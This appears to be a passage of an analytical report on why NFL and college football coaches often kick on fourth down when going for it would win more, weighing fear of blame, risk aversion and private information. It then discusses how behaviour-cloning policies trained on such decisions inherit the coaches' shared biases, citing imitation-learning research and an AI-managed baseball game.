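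Teams kicked most from the 2-yard line, where the smallest blame cost is enough to justify a kick. If coaches were instead averse to losing ground, they should have kicked less there than in the first situation, because justifying the kick would take a stronger aversion. This comparison favours the blame explanation, but the key row has only nine kicks, so the evidence is suggestive at most. Neither motive explains the 1-yard line, where teams kicked about half the time even though justifying a kick there takes by far the strongest motive. Perhaps c varies with the situation.

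### Job security and boldness

Comparing coaches with each other is a better test, because some have much more to fear than others. Owens and Roach (2018), in *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list*, compared head coaches in college football. They used historical data to predict whether a coach would lose his job or move up to a better one after each season, based on what was known before it began. They turned the predictions into two indices and compared these with the coaches' fourth-down decisions.

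Coaches who were more likely to lose their jobs went for it less often, and those who were more likely to be promoted went for it more often. Roach told MTSU (2020), his university's news service, that coaches in general are too conservative to maximise their chances of winning, even after accounting for distance and score. Coaches with less job security therefore tended to make worse choices for winning.

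This result is impressive because the opposite would have been easy to predict. A coach who needs wins to keep his job has an extra reason to choose the option that wins more. Like a trailing team, he also has a reason to take risks. If an ordinary season will get him fired, he needs an extraordinary one, and gambling makes one more likely. Holmström's underrated manager takes risks for a similar reason. If job security affected coaches only through the number of games they won, the coaches in most danger of being fired should have been the boldest.

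The blame model can explain Owens and Roach's finding that insecure coaches are more cautious, but only with a further assumption. Because c is measured in win probability, it equals the career damage from a failed gamble divided by the career value of one more percentage point of winning. Both probably rise when a coach's job is in danger, so the damage has to rise faster to produce this caution. That is plausible, because an owner who already doubts a coach may fire him after one bad decision, but nobody has measured it directly.

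The main rival explanation is team quality. Coaches in danger tend to have weak teams, and a weak offence gains the needed yards less often, so kicking may be the right choice for them more often. Owens and Roach used other relevant data alongside their indices, and the case that coaches kick to avoid blame depends on how well those data measure the offence's strength. A weak team also has a reason to go for it, however, since underdogs benefit more from risk. Causation could also run the other way, if a timid coach loses a few extra games and his poor record then puts his job in danger. Predicting job security before the season prevents that season's decisions from affecting the index, but a lifelong habit of caution would affect both the index and the decisions.

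Evidence from outside sport controls better for ability. Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, models decision makers whose good reputation protects them if an outcome is bad, so they have less need to follow the herd. She tested this on stock analysts at brokerage firms by comparing award winners with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award. The results were broadly consistent with her model. Stock analysts aren't coaches, but Owens and Roach found the same pattern, in which people with more secure reputations are more willing to depart from the herd.

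### Whether coaches pay for failed attempts

The blame account assumes that failed attempts hurt coaches, or at least that coaches believe they do. Most of the direct evidence for this is what coaches say. In November 2024, the Philadelphia Eagles passed up two field goal attempts, failed on both fourth downs, and beat Jacksonville 28–23. Coach Nick Sirianni said afterwards that "nothing is really said" when a fourth down works and that he understands there will be questions when it doesn't. *The reward isn't always greater than the risk for aggressive coaches* (Maaddi, 2024) reports that his decisions dominated the conversation after the game, even though his team had won. This is the asymmetry in the model, where coaches are blamed for failure and get almost no credit for success.

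Sirianni kept making such decisions anyway. BYU's *Risk it or kick it*, which describes a study of 85 NFL coaches, ranks him sixth in willingness to take risks. In it, Sandholtz, one of the researchers, says that coaches think about their reputation as well as winning or losing.

In ESPN's *If I Only Had The Nerve*, Michael Lewis, who wrote *Moneyball*, considers who might punish coaches for going for it on fourth down. He doubts that fans do, since they usually yell for the team to go for it when the distance is short. Owners leave such details to the coach and mostly want to win. Reporters second-guess decisions that fail, but coaches tend to hold reporters in contempt. That leaves other coaches, whose good opinion keeps a coach employed in football after he loses a job. In Lewis's view, a coach who goes for it far more than his peers implies that they don't know their business. They can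 accuse him of malpractice if it fails and still call him a gambler if it works.

Lewis argues by elimination and from his own impressions, so his explanation is more a hypothesis than a finding. But it fits Scharfstein and Stein's model, in which a manager gains little from succeeding alone. It also fits the response of Bill Cowher, a successful coach, when a reporter showed him Romer's paper. He said that if coaches all listened to the professor, "we may be all looking for professor jobs".

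Firing records are less helpful. Berri, O'Sullivan and Simmons (2021) find that older coaches and coaches with poor results are more likely to be fired, but this doesn't show that failing on fourth down adds to the risk. If anything, it suggests that career concerns should discourage excessive kicking, since kicks that reduce a team's chance of winning also raise the coach's risk of being fired. A proper test would compare firing rates among coaches with equal records who had failed on fourth down at different rates.

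Even that test could mislead, because a strong fear of being fired can itself keep firings rare. Coaches who expect to be fired for unpopular gambles will avoid them, and those who do gamble will mostly be the ones who can do so without losing their jobs.

### Rival explanations

Ordinary risk aversion is not a serious rival explanation. A football game has two results (ties are rare). If a coach puts a value W on winning and L on losing, his expected value is L + P(win) × (W − L). This rises with P(win) however low L is, so even a coach terrified of losing should make whichever choice is most likely to win the game.

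Romer therefore considered a stranger preference, that coaches, owners or fans might care about the win probability during the game and dislike seeing it fall. Kicks do keep it steadier. Ruscio and Guiliano describe an analysis by Yam and Lopez in which kicks lowered win probability by 1 point on average, with most results close together. Attempts raised it by 1 point on average, but the results were more spread out and fell into two separate clusters. Marginal Revolution's *Do football coaches maximize returns?* (2006) reads Romer's suggestion as a wish to stay in the game until the end for its own sake. That makes sense late in a close game, but a failed attempt in the first-quarter example still leaves a team with a 47% chance of winning.

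People do behave this way in laboratories, where no career is at stake. Romer cites experiments by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which the prizes in a lottery were tickets to another lottery. In the gambles most like a fourth down, people gave up a good deal of probability for safety. *Revisiting Romer* (Goff and Locke, 2019) studied 12 seasons of NFL decisions and found strong indications that attitudes to risk influence them. But a coach who fears criticism also gives up wins for safety, so measuring how much he gives up doesn't show whether he fears criticism or dislikes risk. Romer thinks a threefold weight on losses is very large to come from a dislike of risk alone.

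Alternatively, coaches may want only to win but misjudge the odds. Most rely on experience and intuition, and failed attempts may be especially memorable. But to prefer kicking, a coach who cares only about winning would have to believe that an attempt succeeds less than 39% of the time in the running example, where the true rate is about 64%, and less than 18% of the time at the 2-yard line, where it is about 43%. Coaches would have to be making errors this large about very common plays that they spend their working lives studying.

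There is good evidence that coaches misread smaller things, such as fourth-down results from earlier in the same game. Roach and Owens (2024), in *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance*, found that NFL coaches react more strongly to failures than to successes, and that overreacting to failures makes their later decisions worse. Roach and Owens attribute this to a belief in momentum and to the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Coaches with a background in coaching the offence accounted for most of the effect.

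Roach and Owens's result supports the mistaken-belief explanation, but fear of blame would produce a very similar pattern. A coach who has already failed once in a game can expect much more criticism for a second failure. Roach and Owens suggest that coaches with an offensive background may be more accountable for the details of these plays, which could make them more worried about blame as well as more influenced by recent failures. Lefgren, Platt and Price find a clearer case of misjudgement in *Sticking with What Barely Worked*. Coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a narrow loss than after a win, although narrow losses do not help predict future success.

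Plain ignorance is a less plausible explanation. Reporters showed Romer's paper to several coaches, and at least one had studied it himself. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Decision making under cognitive pressure* (2021) reports an interview with Bill Belichick of the New England Patriots, who had read the paper and later used it. His case fits both explanations, because he learned that going for it was better, and he was also on his way to winning six championships with New England, so he could withstand some criticism. Romer pointed out that the two explanations should become distinguishable over time, because better data would correct a mistaken belief but would not change a preference.

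Private information is the explanation most favourable to the coaches, and it is certainly part of the truth. Lopez's measurements of exact distance showed that coaches were acting on information missing from the public record. But if coaches went for it only when they knew their chances were unusually good, their attempts should have gone much better than average. Romer compared 1,338 fourth-down attempts with what third-down plays would predict and found an average difference of only 0.006 points. Some of those teams were desperate, which could have hidden an advantage, but when he adjusted for the score and the betting odds, the attempts looked very slightly worse than the third-down plays.

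Coaches also had some reason to distrust the advice. Ruscio and Guiliano tested two popular charts, one of them Romer's, that recommend a decision from field position and distance alone. Across 19 seasons, following either chart was only weakly associated with winning. A model that also used the score, the clock, the weather and the betting odds did much better, so a coach who ignored the chart was sometimes using information that it lacked. Brill and colleagues also found that many decisions are too close to call, which means coaches can reasonably disagree about them. Neither point explains why coaches who depart from the advice so often do so by kicking.

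The last possibility is that coaches are giving their employers what they want. If fans dislike swings so much that they would buy fewer tickets, kicking could maximise profit even if the team wins less. If the owner dislikes swings, he is entitled to give up some wins to avoid them. In either case the kicks are not errors, because winning isn't the team's only objective. The idea is coherent but has little evidence behind it. Lewis's impression of what fans shout suggests that they would rather the team kicked less, and he sees no sign that owners want more punts.

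### What a learner should do with a kick

Several of these explanations could be true of the same kick. A coach might slightly underestimate his chances, worry about the questions afterwards, and have a kicker in excellent form. The evidence on job security makes fear of blame the best-supported reason why coaches' apparent errors run in the same direction. Private information explains part of the apparent gap, and misjudgement makes some individual decisions worse. None of the studies estimates how much each cause contributes, which matters because each calls for different treatment. In the table, copying a kick means keeping it as the right answer, correcting it means estimating the distortion and removing it, and discarding it means ignoring the choice and learning from results instead.

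| Why the coach kicked | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blame avoidance | Correct | The choice mixes the aim of winning with a personal cost that the learner doesn't share |
| Herding | Discard | The choice repeats a convention and adds little evidence about which option is better |
| The coach's own dislike of swings | Correct | The preference is real, but it belongs to the coach and not to the task |
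| Mistaken beliefs | Discard | The coach's goal is sound, but results are a better guide to the odds than his choice is |
| Private information | Copy | The choice reflects facts missing from the record; recording those facts would be better still |
| Fans' or owners' wishes | Copy | The task objective was wrong, provided the learner is meant to serve those people |

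## The slow uptake of analytics and what it reveals

Romer expected time to show whether coaches kick because they dislike risk or because they misjudge the odds, since better data, faster computers and formal analysis would correct only a misjudgement. Two decades later, coaches go for it far more often, which suggests that they had been misjudging the odds. But the timing also fits another explanation, that many coaches roughly knew the odds and waited until going for it was safe for their careers.

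### A long wait and a sudden change

Virgil Carter, a former NFL quarterback, and Robert Machol argued in 1978 that coaches should be much bolder near the opponent's goal line. Romer found the same caution 20 years later. The table shows what coaches did before and after his paper. The figures for 1994, 2004, 2014 and 2024 come from Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025), and the rest from NBC Sports' *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020). Attempts per game are a better guide than total attempts, because the league played 224 games in 1994 and 272 in 2024.

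| Season | Attempts | Attempts per game | Success rate | How often teams went for it on fourth and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 | 2.1 | 48% | – |
| 2004 | 456 | 1.8 | 48% | – |
| 2014 | 451 | 1.8 | 46% | 42% |
| 2017 | – | – | – | Under 50% |
| 2019 | 609 | 2.4 | 45% | – |
| 2020 (first weeks) | 154 | 2.4 | 55% | 69% |
| 2024 | 766 | 2.8 | 57% | 71% |

Nearly a decade after Romer's paper, teams were going for it on fourth down no more often than before the paper, and slightly less often than in 1994. Scientific American reported that teams went for it on about 14% of fourth downs from 2002 to 2006, then 17% the following year. Aaron Schatz, who ran the website Football Outsiders, told the magazine that everyone who analysed football thought coaches went for it too rarely, but that coaches continued to do so.

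The fourth-and-1 rate rose by about 20 percentage points between 2017 and 2020 and has hardly moved since, so most of the later growth in attempts probably came from longer distances. Fox Sports counted plays in which a team went for it inside its own 40-yard line before the fourth quarter, and found nine in 1994 and 67 in 2024. Few teams have to gamble that early, so desperation doesn't account for the change.

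Fourth-down attempts rose again in 2025. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* gives a record 30.75 per team, up from 16.72 a decade earlier, although PFF's counts run higher than those in the table. There is no comparable league-wide figure for the 2026 season yet, but coaches are still taking these risks. In October, Detroit's Dan Campbell went for it on his own 24-yard line late in a game, and Smith reported in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more* (2026) that Chicago's coach was attempting more fourth downs than Campbell.

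### Why it took so long

The result of Romer's test depends on the seasons tested. The gap was still open in 2013, the last season Goff and Locke studied, and they blamed risk aversion more than faulty handling of information. A few years later, coaches changed their behaviour. If a simple dislike of risk had caused the gap, that dislike would have had to fade across most of the league in about three seasons, which would be an unusually fast change in preferences.

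Explaining the delay by mistaken beliefs has the opposite difficulty, because coaches had plenty of time to correct them. Michael Lewis pointed out in ESPN in 2006 that Romer's paper had been online for more than four years. But a coach could know the paper and still doubt it. Schatz himself warned that defences would play very differently against a team that often went for it, which would change the success rate. Nobody could settle that question while so few teams went for it. Once some did, the others could watch the results, and the success rate rose as attempts increased. Learning could therefore have been slow for years and then fast.

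Better offences also played a part. In the opponent's half, teams converted 64% of their fourth-and-1 attempts in 2014, the same rate as in Romer's example, and 72% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of those fourth downs on which they tried to convert rose from 70% to 88%. In the running example, the higher conversion rate should hardly matter to a coach who only wants to win, since 64% was already far above the break-even rate of 39%.

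For a coach who fears blame, it matters a good deal. With a 64% chance of success, a blame cost of 6.7 points is enough to justify a punt. At 72%, going for it gains 3.2 points of win probability and fails only 28% of the time, so justifying a punt takes a blame cost of 3.2 / 0.28, or about 11.4 points. Every coach whose blame cost lies between those two figures would switch to going for it without fearing criticism any less. (This assumes that kicking is worth what it was in Romer's day, although kickers have improved too.)

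Rule changes came too late to cause the jump. Teams were already going for it on 69% of fourth-and-1s four years before the first of the new rules on kickoffs and kicking balls. In December 2025, Newsday attributed that season's record-low punting partly to these rules and partly to bolder coaches. Since 2024, the kickoff rules have moved the receiving team's average starting position forward by more than five yards. On Romer's scale, five yards are worth nearly 0.3 points, which the opponent now gains in field position after each score. This makes a near-certain field goal slightly less attractive compared with a risky try for a touchdown.

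Fear of blame can by itself produce a long wait followed by a sudden change if coaches get less blame for doing what others do, because each coach who switches makes switching safer for the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blame a coach fears equals his personal maximum multiplied by the share of the league that kicked in that situation last season, and that these maximums are spread evenly from 0 to 40 points. With a 64% success rate, the league settles at about 21% going for it. If the success rate then rises to 72%, the share going for it climbs to 36% the next season, then to 45%, 52%, 59%, 69% and 92% in the seasons that follow, and after that everyone goes for it.

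The shape of the curve can't show which explanation is right, because learning from other teams' results would spread in much the same way. Other competitions help a little. In college football, CBS Sports' *No punt intended* reports a go-for-it rate of 21.2% in 2018 and 25.4% in 2024, a smaller and steadier rise. In hockey, TSN reported a shift towards earlier goalkeeper pulls, which came a few years before the NFL's jump. Better football offences can't have influenced hockey coaches, so the two sports may share a cause, most obviously the spread of analytics. But one approximate date is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the analysts taught coaches something or protected them.

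### Analysts as teachers and as cover

A public model can shift blame from failed fourth-down attempts towards kicks, because a coach can cite it when an attempt fails and his critics can cite it when he kicks. The New York Times launched such a model in 2013, a "4th-Down Bot" whose recommendations readers could compare with coaches' decisions. The NFL's *Going for it on Fourth Down Becoming the New Norm* (2020) describes a wide gap between the two at the time and attributes the later change to the growing use of analytics. But teams still kicked on most fourth-and-1s four years after the bot appeared, so publishing the right answer was evidently not enough to change coaches' decisions quickly.

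Some sportswriters now defend failed fourth-down attempts. theScore's *Inside the NFL's 4th-down numbers and this season's interesting trend*, written during the 2022 season, judged that Green Bay had been right to throw on short fourth downs late in recent losses, even though the team had converted only two of its 11 attempts, the worst record in the league. The Jet Press' *Jets made the 'right' call to go for it* (2026) defended New York's coaches after several failures. Aggressive play has even become a selling point: before a game in Munich in November 2026, Smith (2026), in *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches*, told German fans that they would probably see both teams go for it.

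This is what we would expect if coaches were being blamed less, but the evidence is a handful of articles, one of them from a fan site. The questions Nick Sirianni faced in 2024 suggest that coaches still get some blame. Nobody seems to have measured how much criticism followed failed attempts and failed kicks before and after the jump. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether coaches are blamed less than before.

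Teams' own analysts provide better evidence, because we can see what coaches did after the analysts arrived. Cleveland hired Paul DePodesta, a central figure in baseball's analytics revolution, as chief strategy officer in 2016 and built one of the league's largest analytics staffs. In the next four seasons, according to a ranking by the NFL, all three of the team's head coaches went for it on more than half of the fourth downs where that was clearly the right choice, well above the league average. These coaches had little reputation to protect them, since Cleveland lost every game in 2017. Owens and Roach found that college football coaches in that position tend to be more cautious. Cleveland's coaches may have been bolder because the people who could fire them wanted boldness.

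Coaches who became more aggressive may also just have had better advice. The same ambiguity applies to Sean McVay of the Los Angeles Rams, who went for it on 21.6% of fourth downs in 2024 and 32.5% in 2025. The Rams' *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs* links the change to the game management specialists the team hired before each of those seasons. A specialist can give the coach a recommendation in the few seconds he has to decide, and can also share responsibility for the decision. Separating the two effects would require teams that gave coaches the same advice but differed in whether anyone outside knew about it.

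Not every coach wants this kind of cover. Many college coaches consult a book of statistical recommendations, but Missouri's Eli Drinkwitz told CBS Sports that "they pay me to make the decisions, not defer to a book". He still plays more boldly in the first three quarters, when he thinks a team should chase points. His case suggests that bold play can spread to coaches who don't trust the calculations behind it.

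The history is hard to explain if a fixed dislike of risk was the main cause of kicking. It fits a mixture of slow learning, better offences and declining blame, but the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Training data has a vintage

The jump means that the date of a demonstration matters to a learner. Suppose an engineer trains a policy by behaviour cloning and describes each fourth down only by the distance to go. On fourth and 1, the policy will go for it as often as the coaches in its data did, which is 42% of the time with data from 2014 and 71% with data from 2024. If the engineer has the policy always take its most likely action, the 2014 copy will always kick and the 2024 copy will always go for it. Yet the better choice has hardly changed. Romer estimated that in the 1990s, going for it on fourth and 1 early in a game was already right across most of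 the field.

Those two rates cover a mix of scores and field positions, so a change in that mix could explain some of the difference. The NFL's *When are teams being more aggressive on fourth down?* (2019) uses a statistical model to hold the situation fixed. With the score tied at the start of the second quarter, teams facing fourth and 2 at their opponent's 40-yard line went for it 25.1% more often in 2019 than in 2005 to 2018.

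In 2019, Baltimore went for it on fourth and 3 at Kansas City's 9-yard line, with the game tied in the first quarter, and succeeded. The model in the same analysis estimated that a typical team would have gone for it 2.9% of the time, although Romer's values favour doing so there. A policy that matched typical teams would therefore almost never have made Baltimore's choice.

Pooling many years of data produces a policy that may not match the coaches of any year. Brill and colleagues trained a model on 94,786 fourth downs since 1999 to predict whether a coach would go for it, punt or try a field goal. They wanted a baseline to compare with their recommendations, and an average is reasonable for that. Used as a policy, the model would blend coaches from before and after the jump. Brill and colleagues also found that coaches pay almost no attention to the betting odds, even though the relative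 strength of the teams should affect the decision, and the model would copy this habit too.

An obvious remedy is to give recent seasons more weight. The NFL does this when it ranks current coaches by boldness, using data back to 2000 but counting recent years more heavily. That makes sense for predicting what a coach will do next. For a learner that is supposed to win games, it helps only as far as the coaches themselves have improved. Let g* be the rate at which coaches should go for it in some situation, and let bₜ be how far they fell short of it in season t. If season t has weight wₜ and the weights add up to one, then

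copied rate = Σ wₜ (g* − bₜ) = g* − Σ wₜbₜ.

The last term is an average of the shortfalls, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of them. Suppose, for illustration, that teams should go for it on 90% of fourth-and-1s. The table uses the real rates from 2014 and 2024.

| Weight on 2014 | Weight on 2024 | Copied rate | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 42% | 48 |
| 50% | 50% | 56.5% | 33.5 |
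| 25% | 75% | 63.75% | 26.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 71% | 19 |

A policy trained only on the latest season still learns that season's bias, and it has far less data to learn from, since Brill and colleagues' dataset contains only about 4,000 fourth downs a season. Adding the season as an input would avoid blending different years' conventions, but the engineer would still have to choose which year's convention the policy should follow.

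Training only on the boldest coaches has the same limit. The NFL ranked Baltimore's John Harbaugh second in the league for fourth-down decisions from 2018 to 2020. He went for it on 29 of the 42 fourth downs where that was clearly the better choice, so a model that copied him perfectly would still kick on nearly a third of them.

Recent data also wouldn't reveal that the convention had become worse. Coaches might start going for it on fourth down too often, or a few famous failures might make kicking respectable again. A policy trained to favour the latest demonstrations would copy either change, because its training objective doesn't depend on whether the team won.

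## What a policy trained by imitation inherits

Behaviour cloning has one measure of success, which is how well the policy predicts the demonstrator's next action. With enough data, the policy that does best on this measure reproduces the experts' own action frequencies. Take a situation where going for it is right and coaches do so 45% of the time. If the policy goes for it with probability π, its average loss per recorded decision is

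−0.45 log π − 0.55 log(1 − π).

The loss is lowest at π = 0.45, where it is about 0.69. A policy that went for it 90% of the time would win more games, but its loss would be 1.31, nearly twice as high. A policy that always went for it would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to kicks that coaches made. Training would move both better policies towards 45%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this. Suppose k experts with policies π₁ to πₖ contribute equally to the data in every situation. The policy with the lowest loss is then their average:

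π(a | s) = (1/k) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

The expected reward of a policy trained by imitation is the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's, however much data the engineer collects.

### Bias, error and the size of the dataset

The invented coaches from the start of the report show which part of the experts' mistakes an imitating policy inherits. Each coach's estimate of the advantage of going for it is the true value Δ plus the shared bias b plus his own random error. He goes for it if his estimate is above zero, and the record contains only his choice. With Δ at 2.3 points and bell-shaped errors, coaches choose as follows:

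| Shared bias (b) | Typical random error | How often coaches go for it | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 68% | Go for it |
| −3 points | 5 points | 44% | Kick |
| 0 | 1 point | 99% | Go for it |
| −3 points | 1 point | 24% | Kick |

Suppose the engineer has data from coaches like those in the second row. The copied rate will typically be within about five percentage points of 44% with 100 independent decisions, and within about half a point with 10,000. More data brings the rate closer to 44%, not to the 68% that unbiased coaches with the same random errors would produce.

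Some of a coach's error may also be a lasting habit of his own. Recording more of his decisions won't remove that habit, though recording coaches with different habits will. Neither kind of extra data will remove b, the bias that the coaches share.

In the last row of the table, coaches who share the bias but make smaller random errors go for it less often, because their errors are less likely to offset the bias. An engineer who cleaned the data by keeping only the most consistent coaches could therefore get a worse policy.

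### How a copy can be worse than its teachers

A trained policy outputs probabilities, and the engineer has to decide how to turn them into actions. One way is to sample, so that a policy with a 45% probability of going for it does so 45% of the time. Another is to always take the most likely action, so the same policy never goes for it.

In the running example, going for it adds 2.3 points of win probability. Coaches who go for it 45% of the time give up an average of 1.3 points per decision, and so does a policy that samples its actions at the same rate. A policy that learns the coaches' frequencies perfectly but always takes the most likely action never goes for it, so it gives up the full 2.3 points every time and does worse than the coaches.

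Engineers can also choose something in between by setting a temperature τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero the policy approaches always taking the likeliest action. A 45% chance of going for it falls to 27% at τ = 0.2 and to 12% at τ = 0.1. If the coaches had gone for it 55% of the time, lowering the temperature would have moved the policy in the right direction instead. That is why the invented copies trained on the 2014 and 2024 seasons made opposite choices.

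This amplification happens separately in each situation, so we can't predict its size from an average across situations. Brill and colleagues found that coaches went for it on 49% of the fourth downs where going for it was clearly right. If coaches went for it 80% of the time in one half of those situations and 18% in the other, a copy that took the most likely action would always go for it in the first group and never in the second. Its overall rate would be 50%, almost the same as the coaches'. Where coaches already kick nearly every time, as Romer found at the opponent's 2-yard line, any copy will kick too, so there is almost nothing left to amplify.

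Brill and colleagues fitted a model of coaches' fourth-down choices that is close to a cloned policy. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Its inputs are the field position, distance to go, time, score, betting odds and era, with one era covering everything from 2018 on. It mostly predicts punts deep in a team's own territory and field goals near the opponent's goal line, except with one or sometimes two yards to go. The pattern changes late in games, when the score can leave a coach little choice.

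A copy that always took the most likely action would follow those predictions exactly. Romer's values come from an earlier era, but they favour going for it at considerably longer distances, so such a copy would probably kick on many fourth downs when the team would do better to go for it.

On that fourth and 3 in the 2023 New England game, the model gives a 15% chance that a coach would go for it and an 85% chance that he would try a field goal. A copy that samples from these probabilities would kick 85% of the time, and one that takes the most likely action would always kick. Brill and colleagues judged this decision too close to call, so kicking may well have been right. But an engineer would be wrong to read the 85% as confidence that kicking was right, because it measures only how much coaches agree.

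Brill and colleagues didn't evaluate the model as a policy, so the claim that it would make worse decisions than the coaches it imitates is an inference from how the training works. Someone could test this by fitting the model to some seasons, having it make the fourth-down decisions in later seasons, and comparing how much win probability it and the coaches gave up.

### Why some copies beat their teachers

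A model trained to imitate experts sometimes outperforms them. Around 1970, the psychologists Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes found that a simple formula fitted to experts' own judgements could predict the truth better than the experts did, a method called judgemental bootstrapping. Goldberg studied clinicians diagnosing patients from a personality test, and Dawes studied a committee choosing graduate students.

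A formula fitted to an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert, because an expert often has a sensible rule but applies it unevenly, while the formula applies it the same way every time. Suppose an expert's rule, applied consistently, would have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, and random unevenness accounts for 36% of the variation in the expert's judgements. The judgements then have a correlation of 0.6 × √0.64, or 0.48, with the truth. A formula that recovers the rule restores the correlation to 0.6 without any information about the right answers.

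Studies of this kind usually score judgements by their correlation with the truth, which a constant bias doesn't affect. A clinician who rates every patient ten points too healthy gets the same correlation as one who rates them correctly. On fourth down, a constant bias matters because the coach has to choose. If he always undervalues going for it by three points, he will kick whenever its true advantage over kicking is less than three points, and a formula fitted to his judgements would do the same.

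Zhang and colleagues produced a modern version of the same effect in chess. They trained separate models on games from the chess website Lichess, using players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board position or the rules. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

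With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outplayed everyone in their training data only at low temperatures. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than five points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak players often playing reasonably until they blunder at an important moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common one, and a low temperature selects it.

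The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were too similar. To check, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. The three datasets differ in skill as well as variety, so they can't establish the cause, but the result is what one would expect if stronger players mostly share their remaining mistakes.

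Choosing the most likely action amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts. If coaches choose independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 coaches will be right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 coaches it will almost never be right. So although choosing the most likely action let the chess models beat the players they learned from, it would make a model trained on coaches' fourth-down decisions worse than the coaches in situations where most of them wrongly kick.

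Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, show that voting can correct most expert errors when those errors are independent. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They then trained a small language model on paragraphs written from those beliefs. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The false beliefs were spread randomly across many alternatives, so the true answer was usually still the most common.

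Coaches' mistakes on fourth down can't scatter this way. Brill and colleagues point out that the choice is almost always between going for it and one type of kick, since punting makes no sense near the opponent's goal line and a field goal is hopeless from far away. With only two serious options, every coach who gets it wrong makes the same mistake. A vote then needs more than half the coaches to be right, whereas Abreu and colleagues' model could do well with only a fifth right.

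Abreu and colleagues accept that people often share misconceptions, so they tested another way for a model to surpass its sources. In this experiment, experts wrote more often about subjects they knew well. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model reached high accuracy even though each expert knew at most 10% of the facts. Better-informed experts supplied more of the data on each subject, so nobody had to label them.

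Coaches can't specialise in this way. A coach has to decide what to do on every fourth down his team reaches, including those he handles badly, so his best decisions don't automatically make up more of the record. An engineer could give better coaches more weight, but would first need to identify them by something other than how often they agreed with the rest.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

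Even a copy of a perfect expert can perform badly. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate this with a game that, in one version, has four doors. The first door needs a long code and has a reward of 1 behind it. The other three open without a code, but one has a reward of 2 behind it and the other two each have a penalty of 2. The door with the reward of 2 changes from round to round, but the expert always knows which it is and opens it.

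The learner doesn't have that information. In its data, the expert opens each of the three free doors about a third of the time, so the copy picks one of them at random and loses an average of two-thirds of a point per round. The best strategy without the expert's knowledge is to work out the code and collect 1 point every time, but the copy never tries the code because the expert never needed it.

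Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the expert's policy and the copy's the imitation gap. They prove that, in each situation the learner can distinguish, a perfectly trained copy follows

π_copy(o) = average of π_expert(s) over all situations s that look like o.

The public record has a gap of this kind on fourth and 1, because it doesn't separate inches to go from nearly a full yard. Lopez found that teams go for it 70% of the time with inches to go and 30% of the time with nearly a full yard. If the two distances were equally common, a policy trained to imitate teams from the public record would go for it half the time at either distance.

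In a league where going for it was right with inches to go and wrong with a full yard to go, a perfect coach would also go for it on half of his fourth-and-1s. His public record could look the same as that of a biased coach who goes for it half the time but should do so every time. More games recorded in the same way would not tell the two apart, but recording the exact distance would. A copy of the perfect coach trained on those distances would also be perfect, though a copy of the biased coach would still be biased.

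The imitation gap is also a reason for caution about judgemental bootstrapping. Some of the inconsistency that a formula removes from an expert's judgements may be the expert's response to relevant information that nobody recorded.

Weihs and colleagues propose a method called ADVISOR, which copies the expert only where the learner can reproduce the expert's choices and uses trial and error elsewhere. Its training objective in each situation is

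w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (loss from trial and error).

The weight w is close to one when a second policy, trained only to copy the expert from what the learner can see, predicts the expert's action well, and falls towards zero when it predicts badly. ADVISOR outperformed pure imitation, pure trial and error, and several combinations of the two on simulated tasks including navigation and mazes.

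The method addresses missing information, though, so it probably wouldn't remove a bias that coaches share. The learner would copy that bias most readily where it is strongest, because coaches are most predictable there. If a coach kicks every time from the 2-yard line, w would be close to one and the learner would copy the kick.

### The Oakland Ballers' AI manager

In September 2025, the Oakland Ballers, an independent baseball team, let an AI program manage one home game. Ynetnews' *From moneyball to machineball* reports that programmers built it in two weeks and named it Aaronalytics, after the team's manager, Aaron Miles. The program chose the batters, pitchers, fielding positions and substitutions, and Miles carried out its instructions from a tablet. The game would be a rare public trial of a policy trained to imitate a manager if the program had learned from Miles's past decisions,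 but neither Ynetnews nor Medicine Hat News' *Oakland Ballers to use artificial intelligence to manage Saturday home game* (2025) describes the training data.

In the eighth inning, with Oakland leading 2–0, the program called for a new pitcher. The opponents soon tied the game and the crowd booed. The program then brought on a substitute batter, and Oakland won 3–2. Miles said afterwards that he would have made the same moves. That is the only public evidence of how closely the program matched him, and he said it after a win, when he had already seen the program's choices. For a fair comparison, he would have had to write down each decision before looking at the tablet. Even then, close agreement would show only that the program copied him well, not that the moves were good.

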